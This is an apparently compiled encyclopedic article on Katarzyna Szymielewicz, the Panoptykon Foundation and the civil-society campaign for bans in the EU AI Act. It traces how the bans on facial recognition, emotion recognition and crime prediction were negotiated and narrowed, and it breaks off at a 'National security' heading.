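# Katarzyna Szymielewicz, Panoptykon and the campaign for prohibitions in the EU AI Act

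## Szymielewicz, Panoptykon and the making of the AI Act

Katarzyna Szymielewicz is a Polish lawyer and activist who co-founded the Panoptykon Foundation, a digital-rights organisation, in 2009. Between 2021 and 2024, Panoptykon and other European civil-society groups campaigned for an outright EU ban on certain uses of artificial intelligence, including facial recognition in public places, emotion recognition and crime prediction. They wanted these bans included in the AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689), the EU's general law on AI, which lists prohibited practices in Article 5.

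The European AI Fund's *Interview with Katarzyna Szymielewicz from Panoptykon*, from summer 2023, introduces her as Panoptykon's head of strategy and advocacy. She was also vice-president of European Digital Rights (EDRi), the network through which most of the campaign ran, from 2012 to 2020, but left that post before the Commission proposed the AI Act. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties, where she is a senior adviser, lists her subjects as algorithmic accountability, the explanation of AI-supported decisions, and the business model of large technology companies.

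Panoptykon monitors Polish and EU legislation, brings court cases, works with the media and runs educational projects. It joined EDRi in its early days. In 2024 Szymielewicz told the journalist Maximilian Henning that two lawyers, including her, worked on EU matters and two more on national ones, and that they had to choose which issues to take on. In *No change has happened, absolutely none*, Henning calls her the leader of Panoptykon's European advocacy. A team that small has obvious reasons to work through joint statements, and Szymielewicz told the European AI Fund that civil-society groups need "to speak with one voice to get heard".

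### What a ban does that high-risk status does not

The Act classifies AI systems by risk. The official description, which the Council of the EU circulated in 2026, has four categories: unacceptable risk, high risk, transparency risk, and minimal or no risk. Spam filters fall in the last category and carry no duties. Chatbots fall in the transparency category, where the main duty is to tell people they are dealing with a machine.

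The Act allows high-risk systems, subject to duties such as risk management, documentation and human oversight. In *Sztuczna inteligencja pod kontrolą* ("Artificial intelligence under control"), Łuczyn (2022) described the procedure in the Commission's proposal. The provider, meaning whoever develops the system, would put it through a conformity check, register it in an EU database, sign a declaration of conformity and attach the CE mark. A substantial change to the system would require a new check. The provider would usually do the check itself, but for biometric identification an outside body would have to take part unless the provider followed recognised EU standards or specifications.

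A company can't make a prohibited system lawful by completing paperwork, so a ban doesn't depend on how honestly the company has assessed itself. Breaking a ban also carries the heaviest penalty in the Act, up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, according to Pingen (2025), in *Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*. But a practice that falls just outside the wording of a ban drops at least one risk category, and may be legal there. A ban also rules out uses that safeguards might have made tolerable, which is the usual reason for preferring high-risk status.

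### From proposal to law

The European Commission drafts EU laws such as the AI Act. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the governments of the member states, then each settle on their own version, and the three institutions negotiate a final text in closed meetings called trilogues. The Commission published its proposal on 21 April 2021, and the Council agreed its position in December 2022. Parliament adopted its own on 14 June 2023, by 499 votes to 28 with 93 abstentions. Negotiators held a first "handshake" meeting the same day, as CDT Europe (2023) reported.

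Negotiators reached a political agreement on 8 December 2023. European Civic Forum, which gives this date in *After the trilogues, the EU AI Act falls short of needed guarantees* (2023), complained that outsiders could see little of the talks. Parliament approved the result on 13 March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions, according to its press release, reprinted in the blog post *The Control of the Self and the Autonomous Virtual Collective Self* (2024). The Council approved it on 21 May, and the Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. Its prohibitions have applied since 2 February 2025, as the German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, notes in *Prohibited practices*. Two days later, the Commission published its non-binding guidelines on Article 5.

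The Commission first proposed banning four practices: subliminal manipulation that causes harm, exploiting the weaknesses of certain vulnerable groups, social scoring by public authorities (rating people on their behaviour or traits and treating them worse because of it), and police use of real-time remote biometric identification in public, which matches faces or other bodily features against a database as the camera films. The adopted Article 5 kept those four bans in altered form and added four more: crime prediction based solely on profiling, untargeted scraping of facial images, emotion recognition at work and in education, and biometric categorisation that infers sensitive traits.

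The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the AI Omnibus, amended the Act with effect from 27 July 2026. It added two more prohibitions, one on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material and one on systems that produce realistic intimate or sexually explicit material of an identifiable person without that person's consent. Both take effect on 2 December 2026, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *The 2026 revision of the AI Act* (2026). The ban on "nudification" followed a scandal over the chatbot Grok, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*. The campaign had not asked legislators to prohibit either practice in 2021.

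The same regulation postponed the high-risk rules, which were due in August 2026. The Council of the EU's *Timeline* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products. The bans already apply, but where campaigners asked for a ban and got high-risk status instead, most of the duties that come with that status are not yet in force. Data-protection law still applies in those cases.

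### The campaign on paper

Panoptykon made most of its demands about the bans jointly with others, and its contribution to the joint texts varies. The earliest is EDRi's *Letter to President of the European Commission Ursula von der Leyen*, from April 2021, shortly before the proposal came out. Panoptykon was one of fifteen signatories, and there is no sign that it helped draft the letter. The signatories had seen a leaked draft of the proposal from January. They welcomed the idea of a list of prohibited practices but found gaps in it: predictive policing, AI at borders, the recognition of sensitive characteristics, and biometric mass surveillance, the campaign's umbrella term for using bodily data to watch people indiscriminately in public. They objected most strongly to a clause that would have let public authorities continue the "prohibited" practices in the name of public security.

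Panoptykon did help to write the next text, the civil-society statement of 30 November 2021. The statement, reproduced in Amnesty International's *An EU Artificial Intelligence Act for Fundamental Rights* (2021), names ten drafting organisations, listing EDRi, Access Now and Panoptykon first. Statewatch's *EU: Artificial Intelligence Act must put human rights first* counted 115 organisations behind it at launch, while the statement itself gives 114. It is the fullest account of what the coalition wanted. The second of its nine goals goes through Article 5 point by point, proposing deletions and additions. The drafters didn't indicate who had written which passage, so Panoptykon can be credited only as a co-drafter of any single demand.

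In October 2022 Panoptykon commissioned the report by Łuczyn mentioned earlier from Polityka Insight, a Warsaw analysis firm. It wanted to draw the attention of Polish officials, businesses and media to the Act while Parliament was still working on its amendments. The report carries a notice that Panoptykon had no influence on its arguments, and it reads like a briefing. Łuczyn set EDRi's demands beside those of industry groups such as the European Tech Alliance, which wanted the risk categories to take account of context so that harmless tools would escape heavy duties. In places he gave his own view. He observed that under a Czech proposal to exempt systems that do not decide without human supervision, a provider could lower the risk artificially by having a person formally sign off each result. The report is good evidence of what was in dispute in 2022, but not of Panoptykon's own position,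 except in one passage where Łuczyn cites the foundation's Polish page on AI regulation.

Panoptykon was again a drafter, this time one of fourteen, of EDRi's *Civil society urges European Parliament to protect people’s rights* (2023), which was dated 19 April 2023 and addressed to members of Parliament before they voted. The drafters asked for rights for affected people, accountability and transparency from those who use AI, and a list of full bans. Nine days later, Panoptykon Foundation (2023) published its own short call, which links to the joint text and repeats whole sentences from it.

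In August, Filip Konopczyński analysed the three institutions' versions in *One Act to Rule Them All* (2023), a text written for the foundation alone and published in Verfassungsblog. Panoptykon, which published his articles on AI that year, also ran the piece on its own site. He thought Parliament's text was much better than the other two and credited campaigns that the EDRi network had coordinated with two of its improvements: an assessment of a high-risk system's effect on fundamental rights, and procedural rights for citizens. He was hardly a neutral judge of the campaigns' influence, but the 2021 coalition statement had asked for both well before Parliament voted.

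Panoptykon signed the last of these texts, a letter of 23 October 2023 to Brando Benifei and Dragoş Tudorache, Parliament's two lead negotiators. Access Now's *European Parliament must stand strong on AI Act fundamental rights protections* lists twelve signatories. They wrote on the eve of a trilogue session, when Parliament's bans were already under negotiation, and asked the negotiators to keep what Parliament had voted for. A broader appeal by 150 organisations in July, EDRi's *Civil society calls on EU to protect people’s rights*, belongs to the same phase, but it is a coalition text and Panoptykon's part in it is unproven.

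### How much of this is Szymielewicz's own

None of the joint texts names Szymielewicz as an author. In a listing of English-language pieces on AI by the Panoptykon Foundation, only one item from 2021 to 2024 has her name in the summary. It is a video about the digital profiles that companies build of people, and is unrelated to the bans.

Her own words come mainly from the two interviews, and they are milder than the joint statements. In 2023 she spoke to the European AI Fund about AI in policing and the courts, and asked for "strict regulation, requiring essential levels of transparency and oversight". She also spoke of the urgency of "putting legal boundaries" on the use of remote surveillance. She did not call for an outright ban on any AI practice in either interview. This is weak evidence of a disagreement, since Panoptykon had co-drafted a demand for full bans a few months before the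 first interview, and people speak more loosely to an interviewer than in a list of amendments. Still, the wording of the bans is the coalition's, and quoting it as hers would go beyond the evidence. She led the foundation and directed its advocacy while it helped to write two of the main statements.

### Two demands about the Act as a whole

The coalition also wanted a way to keep the list of bans up to date. Under the proposal, the Commission could add new high-risk systems within eight fixed areas through a delegated act (a legal measure that doesn't go through the full legislative process), but it had no such power over the bans in Article 5. In its 2021 statement, which Panoptykon co-drafted, the coalition asked for the same mechanism to cover prohibited practices, with criteria for deciding what belonged among them. It argued that a closed list would become outdated as the technology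 changed. A serious difficulty is that the EU treaties allow delegated acts to amend only the "non-essential elements" of a law, and it is hard to see a new prohibition, backed by fines, as non-essential.

Legislators did not grant the power. Instead, the Act requires the Commission to review the list every year and report. One such review, the European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), identified a gap over AI-generated intimate images and child sexual abuse material. But negotiators had agreed on the new bans on 7 May 2026, before the Council received the report on 20 May, so the review did not bring about the change. The bans came through ordinary legislation, which took about eight months from the Commission's Omnibus proposal to publication. A scandal sped this up, and a suitable bill was already open. Attempts to ban other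 practices may not have these advantages.

The second demand was for rights for the people on whom AI systems are used. The proposal gave them almost none. It required that people be told when they were talking to a chatbot, but a person whose job application an AI system had rejected might never learn that one had been used. According to Łuczyn, Panoptykon argued on its Polish page that people could not assert their rights without such notice. The 2021 coalition statement therefore asked for notice whenever a high-risk system is in use, a right to an intelligible explanation of decisions taken with AI, and a complaint procedure for public-interest organisations that would oblige the authority to investigate.

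All three found their way into the Act in a reduced form:

- **Notice.** Those who use listed high-risk systems to make decisions about people, or to help make them, must inform the people concerned. This is one of the duties that the Omnibus postponed to December 2027.
- **Explanation.** The right covers decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, and only where they rest on a listed high-risk system. The coalition had wanted it for every system within the Act's scope. Konopczyński had already called Parliament's version too narrow on this point in Verfassungsblog.
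- **Complaint.** Anyone, organisations included, may complain to the national authority about a suspected breach, and the law firm Steptoe points out in Steptoe's *What are the rights provided by the AI Act?* that no personal interest in the matter seems necessary. The authority must take the complaint into account, but the Act does not say that it must open an investigation.

How useful the complaint is therefore depends on national law. In Poland the Ombudsman, Rzecznik Praw Obywatelskich (2025), devoted an opinion on the government's bill to the complaint procedure, arguing that the legislature has a duty to create a proper one. The lower house passed the bill on 11 June 2026 as *Ustawa z dnia 11 czerwca 2026 r. o systemach sztucznej inteligencji* (Sejm, 2026) and sent it to the Senate. Szymielewicz had told Henning two years earlier that Panoptykon's work on AI included monitoring how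 Poland implemented the Act. She also hoped that the Act's public databases would show which AI surveillance systems the Polish state uses, but the exemptions added late in the trilogue had made her less sure that they would.

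## Facial recognition in public places

The operator of a camera network needs a reference database, such as photographs of wanted people, to identify anyone. Software turns each photograph into a template, a series of numbers that describes the face. When a camera films a street, the software finds the faces in the picture, makes a template of each and calculates how closely it resembles every template in the database. If the resemblance passes a threshold the operator has chosen, the system raises an alert. An officer can then compare the two pictures and decide whether to stop the person. With many cameras on one network, the operator can also follow a face from camera to camera and reconstruct the person's route.

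Unlocking a phone uses similar software, but it compares one face with one template, and the owner takes part. A street camera has to scan everyone who passes to find one person. Suppose 50,000 people walk past in a day, one of them is on the list, and the system wrongly flags one innocent face in every thousand. Officers would get about 50 false alerts and at most one correct one. With an error rate of one in 100,000, they would get a false alert about every two days, but the system would still scan all 50,000 people each day. More accurate software can therefore reduce wrongful stops, but it doesn't resolve the complaint about anonymity.

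Live and retrospective identification involve the same steps. According to Verfassungsblog's *AI Act and the Prohibition of Real-Time Biometric Identification* (2024), a live system captures, compares and identifies on the spot, while a retrospective one works on data collected earlier, such as CCTV recordings.

### The demand and the petition

The coalition wanted to ban all remote biometric identification in publicly accessible places, whether live or retrospective, and whether by public bodies or companies. Panoptykon helped draft this demand in the 2021 coalition statement. On 10 May 2022, it and 52 other organisations signed a letter to members of the European Parliament (MEPs), published as Reclaim Your Face's *Members of the European Parliament* (2022). They asked for the ban in the Commission's draft to cover private users and retrospective identification, and for its exceptions to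 be deleted. Phone unlocking and ePassport gates would remain legal. A warning notice beside a camera would not exempt it from the ban.

The campaigners' main argument was that people who can be identified anywhere will stay away from protests and other gatherings. They cited wrongful arrests and the use of facial recognition against Uyghurs in China and protesters in Russia, Serbia and Hong Kong. EU data-protection law already heavily restricts the use of biometric data, and they feared that a narrow ban with exceptions would in practice give police a legal basis for facial recognition that they had previously lacked.

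The letter was part of Reclaim Your Face, a campaign led by EDRi. The campaign began in late 2020, according to Digital Watch's *European Commission registers citizens’ initiative calling for ban on biometric mass surveillance*. Its website lists Panoptykon as a member organisation, but the same list appears under articles from 2021, 2022 and 2024, so it doesn't show when Panoptykon joined or how much work Panoptykon did.

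On 17 February 2021 the campaign launched a European Citizens' Initiative, the EU's formal petition procedure. The organisers needed a million signatures, with support from at least seven member states. Success would have obliged the Commission to respond and opened a debate in Parliament, according to Reclaim Your Face's launch article, *New petition calls Europeans to unite for their future*, but it would not have obliged anyone to legislate. The petition used more cautious wording than the later letter. The European Commission described its target in the registration notice as "indiscriminate and arbitrarily-targeted uses" of biometric data. That leaves some room for a search aimed at one suspect, though the campaigners would reply that such a search still scans everyone else.

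The petition had about 43,500 signatures by April 2021 and 71,000 by May 2022, so well over half of the 71,000 came in roughly the first two months. Collection ended with the total far below a million on 1 August 2022, the date given in Reclaim Your Face's *Statement of Support Form for the European Citizens' Initiative* (2021).

### Did the campaign move Parliament?

In May 2022, groups from Italy, Germany, France and Belgium met several MEPs, including the lead negotiators Tudorache and Benifei. Tudorache then announced that he would personally propose a more comprehensive ban on remote biometric identification in public. Reclaim Your Face counted this among the "amazing results" of its actions, but in the same article it attributed his decision to the views of colleagues in a majority of Parliament's political groups. The campaign named no Polish group at the meetings, so Panoptykon's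 documented role is as a member and signatory.

Tudorache also had official advice in favour of a ban. In June 2021 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national data-protection authorities, and the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, issued a joint opinion on the Commission's proposal. They called for a general ban on the automated recognition of human features, including faces, gait and voice, in publicly accessible places, in any context. This ban was at least as broad as the one the campaign wanted. The Supervisor's office was still arguing that November for the exemptions to be removed, according to Biometric Update's *Public surveillance biometrics in Europe could be crushed*. In Poland, the employers' union ZPP (2022) cited the Board's call for a ban in its own opinion on biometrics. Parliament had also adopted a resolution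 in 2021 against police use of biometric data that leads to mass surveillance.

The campaign may have affected the timing of Tudorache's announcement or made it easier for him to speak publicly, but there isn't enough evidence to credit it with changing his mind. There is a better case that it had an earlier effect on the Commission's first draft. In Reclaim Your Face's *The future of our fight against biometric mass surveillance* (2024), Ella Jakubowska, EDRi's head of policy, argued that the first draft already showed lawmakers listening to the campaign. The April 2021 letter to von der Leyen had listed biometric mass surveillance among the gaps in the leaked draft, and the published proposal contained a partial ban on live identification by police. The sequence fits Jakubowska's account, though others were pressing the Commission on the same point.

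### Szymielewicz on the Strasbourg judgment

Szymielewicz made her own argument about facial recognition in her 2023 interview, where she discussed *Glukhin v. Russia*, a judgment the European Court of Human Rights issued that July. Nikolay Glukhin had travelled on the Moscow underground with a life-size cardboard figure of a jailed protester. Police found pictures of him online, apparently identified him with facial recognition, and used it again some days later to find and arrest him in the underground. A Russian court fined him for failing to give notice of his demonstration. The European Court found that Russia had violated his rights to private life and freedom of expression.

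Szymielewicz told the European AI Fund that the judgment confirmed that more than privacy is at stake. Facial recognition used for political ends, without safeguards and independent oversight, also threatens freedom of assembly and discourages people from taking part in public life. If the AI Act lacked suitable limits, she said, people in the EU would be in a similar position to Russian activists. Governments would write their own rules for police and intelligence services, or organisations like hers would have to bring similar cases before European courts.

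The judgment supports her, but not a total ban. The judges objected to the use of a highly intrusive technology against a peaceful protester, under Russian rules with hardly any protection against abuse. They called for detailed rules and strong safeguards, especially for live identification, and accepted that police need modern techniques to fight crime. A government could argue that a law that allowed only narrow exceptions and required a judge's approval meets this standard. Szymielewicz's own wording is milder than the coalition's demand and closer to the judgment.

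### Exceptions and the systems they require

Her colleague Konopczyński defended the total ban in his Verfassungsblog article for Panoptykon, arguing that even minor exceptions could lead governments to develop or buy live identification systems "just in case". He also mentioned innocent people detained because of errors, and thought the technology would be particularly dangerous when used in migration policy or against political dissenters.

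He argues that an exception for rare emergencies gives police a reason to install cameras, buy software and train staff before anyone asks a judge for permission, because they can't search urgently for an abducted child with a system they don't have. Once they have paid for the system, extending its use takes only a change in the rules, whereas a ban without exceptions removes their reason to buy it.

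The claim that exceptions to a ban on live facial recognition would cause police to buy the technology has two weaknesses. Police can keep a few cameras in a van and use them when needed, without building a permanent network across a city. They can also buy much of the same software for retrospective searches, so a ban on live use alone would not stop them from acquiring it, though this second point supports the campaign's case for banning both live and retrospective use.

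Supporters of exceptions cited emergencies. Margrethe Vestager, then an executive vice-president of the Commission, wanted "strict guardrails" that would limit live facial recognition to specific cases such as terrorism or missing children. The centre-right European People's Party tried and failed to add similar exceptions to Parliament's text in June 2023, as Biometric Update's *EU Parliament approves AI Act amid heated biometrics debates* reported. The Council wanted several exceptions for police.

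The supporters' case for an exception is convincing where police know whom they are looking for. If a kidnapper has taken a child and police have photographs of both, a match at a railway station could save the child's life, and an officer can check a false alert in a minute. An absolute ban would forbid that search. The terrorism example is less straightforward because the software can only recognise people whose faces are in the database, so it will miss an attacker whom police have never suspected. The supporters' examples show that an exception could be useful, but they provide little evidence of how often live matching succeeds where ordinary police work would have failed, and none of how much scanning of other people it would take.

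### From the proposal to the final text

The Commission wanted to ban law enforcement from using live identification, with exceptions. Parliament removed the exceptions, extended the ban to everyone and also largely banned retrospective identification. The final text is much closer to the Commission's proposal.

| | Commission, April 2021 | Parliament, June 2023 | Final Act, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
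| Who may not use live identification | Police and others acting for law enforcement | Everyone | Police and others acting for law enforcement |
| Exceptions to the live ban | Victims and missing children; threats to life and terrorist attacks; suspects in 32 categories of crime | None | Victims and missing persons; threats to life and terrorist attacks; suspects in 16 categories of crime |
| Minimum for the maximum sentence, when searching for suspects | Three years | Not applicable | Four years |
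| Approval after an urgent start | Allowed, with no fixed deadline | Not applicable | Police must request it within 24 hours |
| Retrospective identification | High-risk | Banned, except with a judge's approval in a case of serious crime | High-risk, with a special approval rule for police |

Negotiators shortened the Commission's list of crimes, raised the sentence threshold and set a deadline for urgent cases. They did not extend the ban to private users, prohibit retrospective identification or remove the exceptions, which were the three changes that Panoptykon and the other signatories had asked for in May 2022.

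The three exceptions in Article 5(1)(h) differ in scope. The first covers targeted searches for missing persons and victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation. The second covers a specific, substantial and imminent threat to life or physical safety, or a genuine terrorist threat that is present or foreseeable. A country with a permanently high terror alert could interpret "foreseeable" very broadly. The third covers finding or identifying a person suspected of a listed crime, such as murder, rape, armed robbery or drug trafficking.

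Police may use live identification only to confirm the identity of the person they are looking for, so searching a crowd without a specific target is illegal even under an exception. They must first assess the effect on fundamental rights and register the system in an EU database, although registration can wait in an emergency. A court or an independent authority must approve each use, with limits on time, place and the people sought. Police may start without approval in an emergency, but if approval is then refused, they must stop at once and delete the data and results. They must also notify the market surveillance authority and the data-protection authority of each use.

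The Act's exceptions permit nothing until a member state passes its own law. Each government can allow all, some or none of them, and can set stricter rules than the Act's. A speaker quoted in Biometric Update's *All eyes on AI Act exemptions* warned that this could produce different rules across the EU. Jakubowska complained that the Act moves towards legalising live facial recognition, which she said no EU country had explicitly allowed before. The Act doesn't legalise it directly, but it gives governments that want to do so a model law to copy. EDRi's *How to fight Biometric Mass Surveillance after the AI Act* (2024) describes the result as an "in-principle ban" whose wide exceptions may legitimise the systems. CDT Europe's *Privacy and Surveillance* (2024) warns that the exceptions threaten to undermine the rules. These are fair warnings about what governments may do, but they understate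 how much the exceptions depend on national parliaments.

### The weaker rule for stored footage

For retrospective identification, the Act requires approval when police search for a particular suspect or convicted person. Police can request it up to 48 hours after they start, and the authority that decides need not be independent, as long as a court can review its decisions. They need no approval for the initial identification of a possible suspect from facts directly linked to an offence. The Act prohibits untargeted searches with no link to a crime, a criminal threat or a missing person.

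The offence behind a retrospective search doesn't have to be serious. When negotiators announced the deal in December 2023, they said that these searches would be limited to serious crimes, but the Council's full text of 22 December no longer had this limit. The Pirate Party MEP Patrick Breyer, in *AI Act threatens to make facial surveillance commonplace in Europe*, said that the law would open the way to mass surveillance wherever governments wanted it. The liberal MEP Svenja Hahn called the text an "attack on civil rights", according to Biometric Update's *AI Act facial recognition loopholes are an attack on civil rights*.

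The Act's preamble justifies stricter rules for live identification on the grounds that police may act on a match within minutes, with little chance to check it. This is a good reason to worry more about errors, but a poor one for treating the loss of anonymity differently, since a person who fears being identified at a protest has little reason to care whether it happens that afternoon or the following week. EDRi's *The AI Act isn't enough* calls the distinction between live and later identification arbitrary, which goes too far, but the objection is sound for protests. Moscow police used both methods on Glukhin, first identifying him from pictures on the internet and then using live recognition to find him in the underground.

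This rule is one of the high-risk duties, which the Omnibus postponed to December 2027. Until then, national law and the EU's data-protection directive for law enforcement govern police searches of stored footage. The directive permits biometric identification only where strictly necessary.

### A demonstration in Warsaw

Suppose the Warsaw police want to use live facial recognition at a demonstration. The Act forbids using it just to find out who attends, and no judge can approve that use. The same applies to catching people who spray paint on buildings, because vandalism is not on the Act's list of qualifying crimes. The police would have a permitted purpose if they were looking for a named murder suspect they expected in the crowd, or for someone they had good evidence was about to attack the crowd.

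Even then they would need a Polish law, and Poland does not appear to have one. The first article of its AI act of 3 July 2026 (Dziennik Ustaw, *Ustawa o systemach sztucznej inteligencji*, 2026) lists the act's subjects as market supervision, proceedings over breaches, accreditation of the bodies that assess AI systems, support for AI development, and fines. The list does not include permission for police to use live identification. The act amends ten other statutes, including the one on the Internal Security Agency, but not the Police Act. In its explanatory memorandum (Sejm, *Uzasadnienie*), the government said it was giving priority to supervision and would leave high-risk systems, including those used in public security, to later legislation.

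The Warsaw police therefore cannot use live facial recognition in public places, even in the murder case. The Polish digital ministry's guide, *Zakazane systemy AI*, lists live identification for law enforcement among the banned practices. Panoptykon does not seem to have commented publicly on what the July act means for facial recognition.

The police could still film the demonstration and search the recording later. If someone threw a bottle at an officer, the police could try to match that person's face against a database, and under the Act's future rule they would not need approval for this first identification. They could not lawfully identify everyone else in the recording. Nor could they avoid the live ban by waiting a few minutes, because the Act's definition of live identification includes short delays. The Commission's guidelines generally treat a delay as significant once the person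 has probably left the place.

Article 5(1)(h) would not apply to a shopping centre on the route that used live facial recognition to keep out known shoplifters, unless the centre was acting for the police. The centre would still need a legal basis under the GDPR, the EU's general data-protection law, and it is hard to find one for scanning every customer. From December 2027 the system would also have to meet the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems.

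### What survived

The campaign kept a default ban on live identification by police, with approval required for each use. It also got a separate ban on building or expanding facial recognition databases by scraping faces indiscriminately from the internet or CCTV, which applies to private companies as well as public bodies. This makes it harder to assemble the databases that live and retrospective systems need, though it doesn't affect police photographs or identity-document records.

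The need for a national law may prove the most useful part of the rules for Panoptykon, because a government that wants live identification has to propose it openly and get it through parliament, where a national organisation can oppose it. In 2024, Jakubowska saw this as the next stage of the campaign and called for work to keep the Act's exceptions out of national law. In Poland, the ban on live police identification is in effect complete until parliament passes a law allowing it.

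## Emotion recognition and crime prediction

The Commission's 2021 proposal partly banned live facial recognition but did not ban emotion recognition or crime prediction. It treated police use of both as high-risk. The 2021 coalition statement, which Panoptykon helped to draft, asked legislators to ban both outright. The Council added neither ban to its version. Parliament added both bans in June 2023, and negotiators narrowed them in the trilogue.

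During those talks, the campaign restated its demands in Amnesty International's *EU policymakers*, a September 2023 appeal on police technology. Panoptykon was one of 115 signatories, but there is no sign that it helped draft the appeal. The signatories wanted a general ban on emotion recognition and a ban on all predictive and profiling systems in law enforcement and criminal justice, whether they target individuals, groups or places. Szymielewicz does not seem to have written about either ban herself.

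### Reading a mood from a face

An emotion recognition system starts with a recording of someone's face or voice. The software finds points on the face, such as the eyebrows and the corners of the mouth, and measures how they move. For a voice, it measures pitch, loudness and speed. Developers train the system on recordings that people have labelled "angry" or "calm", and it then gives a new recording the label that best fits its measurements. That label can be wrong even when the measurements are accurate, because people also frown when they concentrate and smile when they are embarrassed.

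This weak link between expression and feeling was one of the campaign's objections, and legislators largely accepted it. The Act's preamble notes that people express emotions differently across cultures and situations, and that even one person does not always express the same emotion in the same way. Campaigners also objected to discrimination. Access Now's *Human rights protections…with exceptions*, published just after the December 2023 deal, cites "aggression detection" products that label images of Black men as more aggressive than those of white men. Finally, campaigners objected that the technology is intrusive, because people have much less control over their faces than over what they say.

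Better software might resolve the objections about science and discrimination, but it would make the intrusion worse, because a system that reads moods correctly reveals more about a person than one that guesses. A drawback of a general ban is that it would also cover tools people choose for themselves, such as an app that tells a blind user how a friend is reacting. The EU's data-protection authorities also wanted a ban in 2021, but they left room for some health uses. The September 2023 appeal mentions no such exception.

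### An office, a school, a police interview and a border

Parliament's ban covered law enforcement, border management, workplaces and education. According to Access Now, negotiators dropped the first two under pressure from member states. Article 5(1)(f) now bans systems that infer emotions "in the areas of workplace and education institutions", except for medical or safety reasons.

Suppose a company sells a program that watches a face, listens to a voice and produces a stress score.

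| Where the program is used | Campaign's demand | Parliament, June 2023 | Final Act, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| On staff in an office | Banned | Banned | Banned |
| On pupils in a school | Banned | Banned | Banned |
| On a suspect in a police interview | Banned | Banned | High-risk |
| On a traveller at a border check | Banned | Banned | High-risk |

The ban prevents police from using the program on their own officers, who are at work, but does not stop them from using it on a suspect in an interview. Statewatch's *Automating Authority*, a 2025 report by Chris Jones and Romain Lanneau on AI in policing and border control, cites an objection to this from the European Data Protection Supervisor. Emotion recognition is banned at work and in education because of the imbalance of power, and the Supervisor considered that reason even more applicable to police, border control and asylum. A government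 could reply that police have crimes to solve, while an employer has no comparable need to know what its staff are feeling. But that reply depends on the software working, which the Act's preamble gives reason to doubt.

High-risk status will give the suspect little protection before the postponed duties start in December 2027. Even then, police and border authorities will register their systems in a part of the EU database that the public cannot see. Since August 2026, anyone using emotion recognition has had to tell the people exposed to it, unless the law permits the system for detecting, preventing or investigating crime. The suspect may therefore never find out about the program, although the traveller at a routine border check should be told.

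Access Now was worried about the medical and safety exceptions, and feared that schools or employers could bring in aggression detection as a safety measure. The *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* interpret the exceptions narrowly. Medical use means diagnosis or treatment, so an employer can't rely on that exception to monitor stress levels across the office. Safety means protecting life and health, which rules out watching staff for signs of theft. A school worried about violence could still try to use the safety exception, but it would have to show that it needed the system.

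The ban does not cover the detection of tiredness or pain, which the Act does not count as emotions, so a haulage company may use a camera that detects when a driver is falling asleep. The Commission also reads the ban as limited to biometric data, which would allow an employer to use software that infers employees' moods from the wording of their emails, subject to data-protection and employment law.

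In its 2026 review of the bans, the European Commission reported that numerous respondents to its consultation wanted a wider ban on emotion recognition, and that several were worried about its use in migration. The Commission saw no immediate need for change, because it lacked evidence that high-risk status fails to protect people's rights, but it flagged the area for further consideration. The high-risk duties were not yet in force, so nobody could have collected evidence of how well they work.

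### Predicting people and predicting places

Some crime prediction systems estimate how likely a person is to offend. They may use information such as the person's age, address and police record. Others forecast where crimes will happen, for example by dividing a city into squares and using past burglaries to predict where the next ones will be. Police can use the estimates to decide whom to watch or stop, and the forecasts to decide where to patrol.

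The campaign wanted to ban both kinds, mainly because police data reflects past policing. Suppose two districts have the same amount of drug dealing, but police patrol one twice as heavily. They will probably record about twice as many offences there. Software trained on those records will rate that district as riskier and recommend more patrols, which will produce more records.

Amnesty International and the other signatories argued that this discrimination is so ingrained that all such systems will reinforce it. That is convincing for drug offences, which police mostly discover by looking for them, but less so for burglary or car theft, where victims report many of the offences. Police must also decide where to patrol, and without the software they would rely on the same records and on officers' hunches. The signatories' other concern, the presumption of innocence, applies mainly to predictions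 about people.

Parliament's ban covered risk assessments of "natural persons or groups thereof" for administrative offences as well as crimes, including assessments based on past criminal behaviour. But it probably would not have covered a map drawn only from burglary reports, because the wording still depended on profiling or on people's traits or past behaviour.

The final Article 5(1)(d) is much narrower. It bans using AI to assess or predict the risk of a person committing a criminal offence only where the assessment is "based solely on" profiling or on personality traits and characteristics. The reason given in Recital 42 is that people should be judged on their actual behaviour. The recital lists characteristics that are not enough by themselves for such an assessment, including nationality, place of birth, number of children, level of debt and type of car.

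The Commission's guidelines treat predictions about places as generally outside the ban, since they do not assess an individual. This changes if police turn the forecast for a district into a score for someone who lives there. A map based purely on places is also not on the Act's list of high-risk police systems, so neither the ban nor the duties for high-risk systems apply to it.

### What "solely" leaves open

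Under the Act, a police force could not give every adult in its region a burglary score calculated from age, address, debts and type of car. Having an officer approve each score would not make the system lawful, because the approval adds no facts about a crime. Adding a token piece of data would not make it lawful either, because the guidelines require any additional element to be real, substantial and meaningful.

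The legal position is less clear if the force adds old convictions to the calculation. A conviction is a verifiable fact about what someone did, but it doesn't link that person to a new burglary. The force could argue that its score no longer rests "solely" on profiling, but a court might answer that using convictions to predict behaviour is itself profiling. Parliament's version would have avoided this argument because it expressly mentioned past criminal behaviour.

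Suppose detectives already have a suspect, whose phone was near three burgled houses and who later sold some of the stolen goods. They use software to compare his movements and contacts with the case files and estimate how likely it is that he was involved. The Act allows this because its ban exempts tools that support a human assessment already based on "objective and verifiable facts directly linked to a criminal activity". According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, this exception also covers assessments of the risk of reoffending.

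It matters that the detectives had facts about this man before they used the software. If they had instead run everyone in the city through a profiling system to find a suspect, they could not rely on the exception. Statewatch similarly says that police may apply these techniques to people they have already singled out, but may not use them to pick people out of large datasets.

The ban is also limited to criminal offences, so it does not cover profiling for immigration, asylum or border control. Protect Not Surveil, a coalition that works on migration and technology, tried and failed to extend it to those areas. The European Data Protection Supervisor found the exclusion of administrative offences unconvincing in light of EU case law.

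### National security

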